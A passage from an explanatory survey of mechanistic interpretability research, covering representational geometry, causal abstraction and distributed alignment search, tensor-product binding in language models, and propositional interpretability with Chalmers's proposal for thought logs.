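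This test describes the points but doesn't establish whether the model uses them. Engels and colleagues investigated this by giving models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly. At the token for the day, the researchers changed the activation's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. Since the rest of the activation no longer differed between days, the information about the day must have come from the circle alone. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, where no day lies, and Mistral's answers indicated that the angle determines which day it uses.

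GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems, so a model can have them without being able to do the arithmetic.

### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed study of a shape in a commercial model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, so a model predicting such text must predict where each line ends. The model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, because its tokens are not labelled with their lengths. It also has to infer the maximum width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits.

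Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve. This curve is a manifold, meaning a curve or surface along which a quantity varies continuously. It is one-dimensional because a single number fixes a position on it, even though it bends through six dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the count from the residual stream almost perfectly ($R^2=0.985$), so a probe's accuracy alone does not show that the model stores the count along one direction.

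A curve that bends back and forth lets the model keep 150 counts distinguishable with activations of similar length, using fewer than 150 dimensions. On a straight line, some activations would have to be far longer than others, and giving each count a direction at right angles to the rest would use 150 dimensions. The bending causes some interference, since counts that are well apart can look slightly similar again.

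Attention heads compare the count with the line width. A simplified version with a plain circle shows how. Place count $i$ at an angle of $2i$ degrees and line width $k$ at $2k$ degrees. Their dot product is $\cos(2(k-i)^\circ)$, which peaks when the line is full. If the head's query matrix first turns the count by 10 degrees, the score becomes

$$\cos\big(2(k-i)^\circ-10^\circ\big)$$

and peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. If count and width were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak near the limit.

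Haiku's "boundary heads" do the same with the real curve. The query comes from the current token and the key from an earlier newline, which carries the width of the line it ended. The head attends strongly to the newline as the current line nears that width. A single head's score is ambiguous. In the simplified version, it is the same with three characters remaining as with seven. Haiku has several heads with different offsets, and their summed outputs distinguish all the distances that matter.

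Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. One flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted to the averages had a 91% chance of ranking a random case that needed a line break above a random case that didn't.

Several experiments support this account. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace mainly hurt predictions where the next token was a newline. Changing only the count within that subspace changed where Haiku broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose disrupted the newline prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried left the newline as the top prediction, and many of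 the more disruptive pairs also drew the heads' attention. The "@@" result is strong evidence because they used the mechanism to find an error that nobody would have expected from reading the text.

Discrete features can also describe the same computation. Ten dictionary features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Two or three are active at once, and their strengths determine a position between them. In an attribution graph, count features and width features feed into features for the distance to the limit. These combine with a feature for the planned word "aluminum" to promote a newline. In this description, the boundary head's rotation becomes a long table of connections between count features and width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax".

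Still, they needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempt, which used only probes and patching, failed partly because they didn't know that the model represents line width and character count separately. Finding the same features in dictionaries of different sizes also wouldn't show that the curve is unnecessary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends one-dimensional features as the basic units and reports that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of some 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary trained. But dictionaries of different sizes also divide Haiku's counting curve into similar ranges.

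Other ordered quantities give less tidy results. Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied three open models in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*. For the depth of nested brackets and the column of a table, one direction captured over 90% of the variation between the average representations of different values. Python indentation needed two or three directions. The size of numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order, although a probe could partly recover it. In one model, the average representations for bracket depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart, so the single direction for bracket depth may mostly separate text inside brackets from text outside them.

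### Beliefs as points in a triangle

A model must often predict text without knowing what is producing it. Researchers study this with hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a visible token at each step. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for every hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, though the term does not imply belief in the everyday sense.

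Take a process with hidden states A and B. In state A it writes "a" 80% of the time and "b" 20% of the time, and in state B the reverse. After each letter, it switches state with probability 0.1. An observer who starts at 50–50 and sees "a" first weighs each state by how well it predicted the letter, which gives $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ for A and $0.5\times0.2=0.1$ for B, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. Allowing for a possible switch, the probability of A is now $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$. The general rule does both steps at once:

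$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},\qquad T^{(a)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.72&0.08\\0.02&0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\eta$ lists the current probabilities, each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the chance of emitting $x$ and moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. A second "a" raises the probability of A to 0.84, and a "b" then lowers it to 0.55. The same letters in the order "baa" give 0.77, so the probability depends on the order of the letters as well as how many there are of each.

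With two hidden states, every possible belief lies on a line segment. With three, it lies in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. For some processes, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal inside the triangle, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on tokens from such a process. They calculated the correct belief for every input, and when they fitted a linear map from the 64-dimensional activations to the three probabilities, the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

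To check that the map was not fitting noise, Shai and colleagues randomly reassigned the beliefs to the inputs, and the map fitted to this shuffled data sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared in the 80% of the data left out of the original fit. In a second process, many different beliefs give the same next-token prediction and differ only in their predictions for later tokens. Distances between the activations, taken across all layers, matched distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) far better than distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The transformer had therefore kept information about tokens beyond the next one.

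Bayesian updating works one token at a time, while attention handles all earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention in a one-layer transformer starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, smaller for more distant tokens. In the two-letter process, the correction for "a" is 0.24, and it shrinks by a fifth with each further step. Two a's give $0.5+0.24+0.19=0.93$ instead of the correct 0.84, and three give 1.09, which is too large to be a probability. The researchers predicted the distorted fractal that attention alone should produce and found it in the activations. After the feed-forward network, the activations closely matched the correct fractal.

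If several hidden processes run at once, tracking every combination of their states soon takes many dimensions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes, which would take 242 dimensions to track jointly but only 10 to track separately. The trained transformers used about 10 and represented each process in its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

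In all the experiments above, the researchers knew the hidden process. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an ordinary language model, Gemma-2-9B, for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Groups of dictionary features can fill out a triangle without encoding a mixture of probabilities, so Levinson tested whether a position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidates passed on at least one set of samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also had a high score when Levinson steered the model towards its corners. That candidate, which seemed to track grammatical person, passed only near the corners and not in the interior, where a real mixture should matter most. So far, the evidence for belief geometry is much stronger in small models trained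 on artificial data than in a model trained on ordinary text.

### States, attractors and flow

A shape shows where activations can lie, and a trajectory shows how they move. Neuroscientists often describe a neural population this way, as do researchers who study recurrent networks, which repeatedly apply one function to their own previous state:

$$h_{t+1}=F(h_t,x_{t+1})$$

The state $h_t$ is the activity of all units at one moment. The flow gives the next state for each current state and input. An attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby states move towards. The two-letter process has one attractor for each letter. If "a" keeps appearing, the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.74, 0.84 and 0.86, and settles near 0.87. For an observer who started at 0.95, it would fall to the same value. A run of b's leads to 0.13.

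Researchers can test such a description by displacing the system's activity from its usual path. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment on mice preparing to make a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity was displaced but quickly returned to its previous pattern. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. This indicates that the undisturbed half had helped to restore the other.

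In a transformer, either layers or tokens could serve as time steps. The residual stream changes step by step from one layer to the next, but each layer has its own weights, so no single update rule governs the whole path, and the path ends after a fixed number of steps. The weights stay the same from one token to the next, but the model computes each activation from lower layers, where attention can reach any earlier position, rather than from the previous token's activation at the same layer. If a researcher disturbs one position and later activations look normal, the model may have just read the undisturbed tokens again. The vocabulary of movement fits best when the model generates text, because each new token becomes part of its next input.

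States and paths are still useful for describing what happens along a prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions matched the bell curve the numbers came from, and its activations lay on curves that varied smoothly with the mean and the spread. They then switched the mean from 300 to 700 after a thousand numbers. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The activations left the region for the first distribution, passed through a region of high uncertainty, and settled in the region for the second. Sarfati and colleagues call the two end points attractors. Activations settle there while the numbers keep coming from the same distribution, but this does not show that they would return if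 an outside intervention moved them away.

### Whether the network uses the shape

Some shapes appear because of how people write. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports the circle of months in simple word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based only on the words that appear near it. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the paper proves that this symmetry alone places the months at sine and cosine positions. The circle survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and uses it to explain why language models place celestial objects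 on a sphere. Word embeddings do no calendar arithmetic, so a circle of months in a model is not evidence that the model does calendar arithmetic.

Averaging activations can also create a shape. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a language model along one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote, switching only between neighbours on an imaginary ring, and trained a small model on the text. The small model's average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order. But activations just after a switch may still carry traces of the previous state, which could produce a ring by pulling each average towards its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation. It remained in a less prominent plane, where the true order fitted better than any of the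 other 2,519 possible orders, so the ring was real even though the first set of averages was poor evidence for it.

A representation may have a real, readable shape that has no known effect on the model's output. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) used documents that changed language every three sentences and topic on a separate schedule. In ten models, a decoder could read how many sentences had passed since the last change. Shifting an activation to the position for another value changed the decoder's reading 94% of the time. They tested one shift on the models' output, from one sentence since the language change to two, and it had no consistent effect on which language came next. The models did respond to the schedule, so they use some information about it. That information may come from elsewhere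 in the model, or a change at one token in one layer may be too small to matter. The evidence from Bassi and Tomar's interventions is similarly limited, because they measured a probe's accuracy rather than the model's output.

Across eight models, *Context Is King* (2026) found that the more closely activations matched a ring-shaped order set by the prompt, the better the model did at identifying neighbours in that order (a rank correlation of 0.83). This would also happen if more capable models were better at both. An intervention gives stronger behavioural evidence if it separates the shape from the information stored in it. Sarfati and colleagues moved activations from a mean of 300 towards 700, either in a straight line or along the curve. Halfway along the straight line, the model's predictions spread out far too widely, while halfway along the curve they stayed much closer to a bell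 curve of the right width. The curve therefore predicts the effect of an intervention better than a single direction does. However, they did this at the last layer, where little remains except the conversion into token scores, so the result is little evidence about whether earlier layers compute with the curve.

Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. The weekday interventions show that the circle matters and that its angle encodes the day, but not how Mistral rotates it by the right number of days. The fractal in the small transformers matches a prediction made in advance, so it is more than a convenient summary. But it mainly shows what an ideal predictor must keep track of. Piotrowski and colleagues had to examine the attention weights to explain how a transformer approximates one. The line-length curve explains the most, because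 Gurnee and colleagues also identified the operations that build, rotate and read it. The geometry still covers only the quantities they could measure and vary. They do not know how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, and they relied entirely on discrete features to describe how it chooses the next word.

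## Describing a network as an algorithm over variables and symbols

An algorithm would supply the step that the weekday circle leaves out. It would read the day and the number, add them, and return to Monday after Sunday. Its units are variables, such as the day, and its relations are rules that compute one variable from others. Such an algorithm is easy to write for a simple task, but it is harder to say what it means for a network to follow one, because no part of an activation is labeled "day".

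An algorithm can give the same answers as a network without describing how the network computes them. For example, one way to find the larger of two numbers is to check which is larger and return it. Another is to add their sum to the difference between them and halve the result, which for 4 and 7 gives (11 + 3)/2 = 7. The two procedures agree on every input, but they can give different answers if we change an intermediate result. Suppose we run each on 4 and 7, but replace its intermediate result with the one it would have computed for 9 and 2. In the first procedure, that result is "the first number is larger", so the answer becomes 4. In the second, the difference becomes 7, so the answer becomes (11 + 7)/2 = 9.

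### Causal abstraction

This is the idea behind causal abstraction, the relation between an algorithm and a network when matching interventions on both have matching effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the condition as

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal L_I)\big)=\mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal H_{\omega(I)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the network, $\mathcal H$ is the algorithm and $I$ is an intervention on the network. Solve gives the value of every variable once the system has run. The map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. For every intervention that $\omega$ covers, we must get the same values whether we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm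 with it.

In the simplest version, each variable gets its own group of neurons, no neuron belongs to two groups, and the translation leaves out any remaining neurons. The translation can also map several states of a group to the same value. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird is trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, "the target was red" explains more than "the target was crimson", because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

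### Swapping a variable between two runs

Researchers usually test the condition with interchange interventions, which patch from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). This is like the patch in the Colosseum prompt, except that researchers use the algorithm to predict the answer in advance.

Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by computing $a+b$ and then adding $c$. The network answers 6 on the base input (1, 2, 3). On the source input (4, 5, 6), $a+b$ is 9. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set $a+b$ to 9, it returns 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, we run it on the source input, record the activation we think holds $a+b$, and insert it at the same place in a run on the base input. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer must change from 6 to 12.

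A single success proves little. Each number in this source is 3 higher than its counterpart in the base, so transferring any two of them also gives 12. A less regular source, (4, 7, 10), separates the possibilities:

| What the inserted activation carries | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (4, 7, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 14 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 18 |
| all three numbers | 15 | 21 |
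| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore repeat the swap on many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network's answer equals the algorithm's. A network that matches the algorithm on 930 of 1,000 pairs scores 0.93. Geiger and colleagues treat such scores as degrees of abstraction, since few networks satisfy the equation exactly. The score depends on which pairs the researcher samples, and it can be high even if the algorithm always fails on one type of input.

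### Finding where a variable is stored

In the addition example, we assumed that we knew which part of the activation to move. If the network spreads each variable over many neurons, no group of neurons will do. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that answers 1 if two on-off inputs are both 1, and otherwise answers 0. Its two middle neurons store the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

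$$y_1=0.94\,x_1+0.34\,x_2,\qquad y_2=-0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2$$

The network's last step undoes the rotation and checks whether the two inputs add up to 2. If the base is (1, 0), the source is (0, 1), and we copy only the second input from the source into the base, the algorithm gets (1, 1) and answers 1. In the network, the base activation is (0.94, −0.34) and the source activation is (0.34, 0.94). Copying the second neuron gives (0.94, 0.94), which the last step rotates back to (0.56, 1.20). These add up to less than 2, so the network answers 0. Copying the first neuron instead also gives 0. But if we undo the rotation on both activations, copy the second coordinate and rotate back, we get (1.28, 0.60), and the network answers 1.

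In a real network nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other researchers developed, learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions the variable may occupy. The swapped activation is then

$$h'=R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}}+m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $R$ is the rotation, $m$ is a list with a 1 for each coordinate that belongs to the variable and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only $R$, so as to raise the probability that the network gives the algorithm's answer after each swap. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs left out of the training. A probe looks for a direction from which one can read a variable, whereas this method looks for a subspace through which one can change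 it.

The best-known early application was to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights from Stanford University. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca whether a price lay within a given range. The model was matched well by an algorithm with two yes-or-no variables, which recorded whether the price reached the lower limit and whether it stayed below the upper one. Suppose the range is 2.00 to 3.00 dollars, the base price is 1.50 and the source price is 2.50. Copying the value of the lower-limit variable from source to base should change the base answer from no to yes. An algorithm that measured the distance from the middle of the range matched poorly, although it gives the same answers. The two-variable algorithm still matched well when the researchers reworded the instructions. Alpaca had learned the task without special training, so the result showed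 that the method could work on networks that weren't built for the experiment.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search considers only rotations and their mirror images, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map may be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that some map then gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five conditions:

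- one could number the possible inputs one by one, as one can with texts;
- no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it;
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own share;
- the network solves the task.

Most of these are easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second, if we ignore rounding. That condition makes the trick possible because, if every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. A complicated enough map can then identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network produce that answer, so the map does the reasoning that we meant to find in the network.

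A proof that such a map exists does not mean that anyone can find it, so they tried to train some. They used reversible neural networks as maps and began with a small network that judges whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, the fit to algorithms that compare the items in each pair got much worse in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stops keeping those comparisons separate. With the more powerful maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, and that apparent finding disappeared. Even when the network had random, untrained weights, the most powerful map reached over 80% accuracy.

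Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear, and changing it should make the model choose the other name. They fitted this algorithm to Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights. It matched untrained models of every size perfectly, including the two smallest, which never learn the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that gets the answers right.

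One reply is to limit the map, for example to rotations. Rotations followed the largest model's progress much more closely, reaching a near-perfect match only after training, though they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. They can also capture some curved representations. The weekday circle, for example, lies in a flat plane, which a rotation can isolate. Still, a network might store two variables in a way that no rotation can separate, and limiting the map would then hide a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues lean towards rotations for the name task but say they cannot justify this formally. They also know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better fit is worth, a question that researchers had already failed to settle for probes.

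The other reply is to require the map to work on new material. The usual check, with new prompts built from familiar names, did not expose the problem. When the test prompts contained only names absent from the training prompts, the powerful map failed. This suggests that it had learned facts about particular names and had not found a variable for their order. The test is a good one because the algorithm does not depend on which names appear, so anything that implements it should not either.

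Both replies still need the assumptions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state which interventions they used and which explanations those interventions cannot distinguish. By that standard, the claim that Alpaca compares a price with two limits means that, among the algorithms linked to Alpaca by a rotation, this one best predicts the results of the tested swaps.

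### Fillers and roles

The variables so far have held single values, but to represent a sentence, the model also has to encode each word's role. If it just summed one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would produce the same activation. This is the same binding problem as with the red circle and the blue square.

Smolensky's tensor product is one way to represent a structure with vectors. It treats the structure as a set of fillers, such as words, each in a role, such as subject or object. Each filler and role has its own vector. To bind a filler $f$ to a role $r$, we multiply each entry of $f$ by each entry of $r$, which gives a grid of numbers written $f\otimes r$. The sum of these grids represents the whole structure.

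Two words are enough to see how it works. A houseboat is a boat and a boathouse is a building, though both contain the same two words. Let "house" be (2, 1) and "boat" be (1, 3), and let the roles be first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1). Then

$$\text{house boat}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{boat house}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\3&3\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

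Adding the word vectors alone would give (3, 4) in both cases. The grids differ, and we can recover the words from them. To find the first word of "house boat", we multiply each row of its grid by (1, 1), entry by entry, and add up the products, which gives (4, 2). We then divide by 2, the squared length of each role vector, to get (2, 1), or "house". The same steps with (1, −1) give (1, 3), or "boat". This recovery is exact if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

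A network could also avoid the binding problem by storing a separate vector for every combination, such as "house as first word". For 300 words and 12 roles, that takes 3,600 unrelated vectors, while the tensor product builds all the combinations from 312. The tensor product also provides a vector for a word in a role where that word has never appeared.

### Looking for symbols in trained networks

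Smolensky offered the tensor product in 1990 as a way to design networks. In August 2026, he and three colleagues reported evidence that ordinary networks arrive at something like it through training. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to replace a network's activations with the output of one formula:

$$E=W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

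The matrix $W$ and the constant $b$ convert the grid into a vector of the same length as the network's activation. The researchers decide what counts as a filler and a role. Training then adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, $W$ and $b$ to minimize the squared difference between the formula's vectors and the network's activations. To test the result, the researchers replace the network's activation with the formula's vector and run the rest of the network. They count an answer as correct only if all of it is correct.

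| Networks | What the formula replaced | Outcome with the best roles |
|---|---|---|
| Four small designs, trained to copy, reverse or interleave up to six letters | The encoding of the list | Average accuracy of 97% or more for every design and task |
| Seven open language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b | The activation at the full stop after a list or sentence | A separately trained decoder usually recovered the words as well as from the real activation, or better |
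| GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar | The activations at all layers for the part of the prompt that varied | Accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own |

A formula with enough adjustable numbers might fit anything, so the failed attempts matter as much as the successes. For the small networks, the best role was a letter's position counted from both ends of the list. Roles based on a letter's two neighbours, which resemble the triples of sounds in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, did worse even though there were 729 of them and only 21 of the position roles. For networks that reverse a list, counting from the right worked well and counting from the left did not, as the task would suggest. Giving every letter the same role failed in all of these networks.

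The result for GPT-OSS is the most important because the formula's vectors were fed back into the language model itself. The seven-model comparison used a new decoder, so it shows what the full stops encode but not whether the models use it. In GPT-OSS, the formula had to treat each token as encoding itself and all the tokens before it, with roles chosen for the task, such as "adjective of the object".

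McCoy and colleagues then edited single parts of a structure. To replace one filler with another, they subtracted the old pair and added the new one:

$$h'=h-W(f_{\text{old}}\otimes r)+W(f_{\text{new}}\otimes r)$$

While GPT-OSS was working out −2 + 3 × −4, the researchers changed the 3 to an 8, which should have changed the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked about 98% of the time. The researchers could also keep a word and change its role. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the model behaved after the edit as if the economists had been the polite ones. Moving an adjective worked 98% of the time in one task, and moving a whole prepositional phrase worked 89% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, with 100 trials each, the average was 90%. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary patch, because the researchers calculated each change from the formula instead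 of copying it from another run.

Changing a filler worked almost as well when they edited only the token concerned as when they also edited the later tokens. Changing a role worked much less well without the later edits. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at one token and the sentence's structure across many.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the formula generalizes to unseen cases, which Sutter and colleagues' powerful maps failed to do. They left certain pairs, such as the letter C in third position, out of its training and then tested it on inputs containing those pairs. If a network stored each pair as an unrelated item, the formula could only guess how to arrange the unfamiliar pairs, and with three of them it would be right one time in six. It did much better than that for nearly all the networks. As a check, they also tried the formula on networks they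 had built to lack systematic binding, and it failed on those.

### Where the formula falls short

For GPT-OSS, arithmetic was the exception. The formula reproduced the model's arithmetic when fitted to all the pairs, but on new pairs it did not clearly do better than guessing. McCoy and colleagues point out that noise could explain this. The result could also mean that the model stores numbers in arithmetic problems less systematically than it stores words.

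The formula fitted less well when small networks had to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The best roles reached only 87% for one transformer. Treating the list as an unordered collection worked fairly well, so these networks seem to encode less structure when the task requires less.

At the full stops after complex sentences, grammatical roles did clearly worse than word positions, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis. The representation there was not a syntax tree, although grammatical roles did work for GPT-OSS on the grammar tasks.

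A good fit also does not show exactly which roles the network uses. A scheme based on position from both ends includes position from the left, so it will also fit a network that uses only position from the left. The formula describes the vectors but not how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues do not think the networks literally multiply fillers by roles, and they leave open how later layers use the result.

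### Symbols within distributed representations

Whether a network uses symbols is a separate question from whether it spreads them over many units. Every number in the grid for "house boat" depends on both words, so the representation is thoroughly distributed, yet each word can be recovered and has a definite role. The grid is therefore a counterexample to the simple form of Van Gelder's conclusion that superposition rules out symbols in the usual sense.

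Fodor and McLaughlin doubted that a constituent recovered in this way has effects of its own. McCoy and colleagues tested this in GPT-OSS by removing one constituent and inserting another, and the model's answer usually changed as it would if the constituent helped produce it. This removes the main reason for thinking that the constituent has no effects, though it doesn't prove that the constituent exists as a separate object inside the model.

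Nothing in these networks guarantees systematic thought, so the classical side is not entirely right. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network may learn well-structured representations only for the combinations in its training data. If so, the network acquires systematicity case by case, as Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted.

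McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's 1988 position that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them. They point out that about one in ten of their edits failed. This is weak support, because the edits would also fail if the model's symbols were exact but the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles. Their better evidence comes from activations at full stops. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder recovered 71% of complex sentences from the real activations and 96% from those the formula produced, although it had trained only on the real ones. The decoder had evidently learned to rely on a pattern that the formula reproduces more cleanly than the model does. But the formula starts from the words of the sentence, so it can also restore information that the model's activation has lost.

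A short conventional program could solve every task in the study perfectly, and the researchers knew in advance which roles to try. For most of what people write to a language model, researchers have no list of roles to start from.

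## Describing a network by its beliefs, goals, emotions and character

People explain each other's actions in terms of beliefs and desires. If Alice takes an umbrella, we say that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. We can explain almost anything a person might do this way, without a list of roles or any knowledge of how brains work.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes explaining AI systems in similar terms, starting from their internals. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that it will rain. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing a proposition, supposing it, or wanting it to be true. Some attitudes come in degrees. For example, someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of rain has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain.

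A description needs to give both the proposition a network represents and the network's attitude toward it. If features for "kill" and "humans" are active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If a model used by a bank represents that members of some group are refused loans, we also need to know whether it believes this or is trying to bring it about.

Many people doubt that language models have minds, and therefore doubt that they can believe or want anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by allowing generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70.

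### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers's main challenge to researchers is to build a thought log, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, a short log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log would also link each attitude to the reasons and mechanisms behind it.

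No log of beliefs could be complete, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France also believes, at least implicitly, endless things that follow from it, such as that Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese. One remedy is to record only the judgements active at the time, which in a network would be found in the activations. The 1990 argument that shared weights contain no separate beliefs was about inactive beliefs, so it does not rule out such a log.

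To write the log, we also need to know what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers takes two principles from philosophical theories of content. The first is the information principle, that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. A neuron in the visual system, for example, represents edges because edges make it fire. The second is the use principle, that a state represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour treat it as being about. The information principle works well for perception but poorly for abstract ideas such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open. Chalmers therefore favours combining them, but each current method relies mainly on one.

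Causal tracing, a form of patching, identifies which activations a model uses to recall a fact. Meng and colleagues corrupted a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer placed the tower in Paris, then restored the original activations one place at a time to find which ones brought the answer back. They then edited the layer they had found so that the model answered "Rome", and the edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had not given the model a belief that it could use in both directions. The method also handles only one fact at a time, which must be chosen in advance, and nobody has yet extended it to goals.

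To train a probe, researchers must already know which propositions are true. They can easily know this for the positions of pieces on a game board, but not for most of what people discuss with a model. Feng and colleagues made probes somewhat more flexible by training one to find names, one to find countries, and one to detect which name goes with which country, so that together the probes could output propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This still works only for the kinds of proposition the researchers planned for. It is also unclear how to train a probe for goals without some independent way of knowing what the goals are.

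Sparse autoencoders do not need a prepared list, so they suit an open-ended log better, but they mostly find concepts. We cannot tell from active features for "Australia" and "hot" whether the model represents Australia as hot. Some features may not even be concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet has one that is active when the model flatters the user, but a person can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept. McCoy and colleagues' formula for binding words to roles, published after Chalmers's paper, could supply some of the missing structure, but it would not distinguish beliefs from goals.

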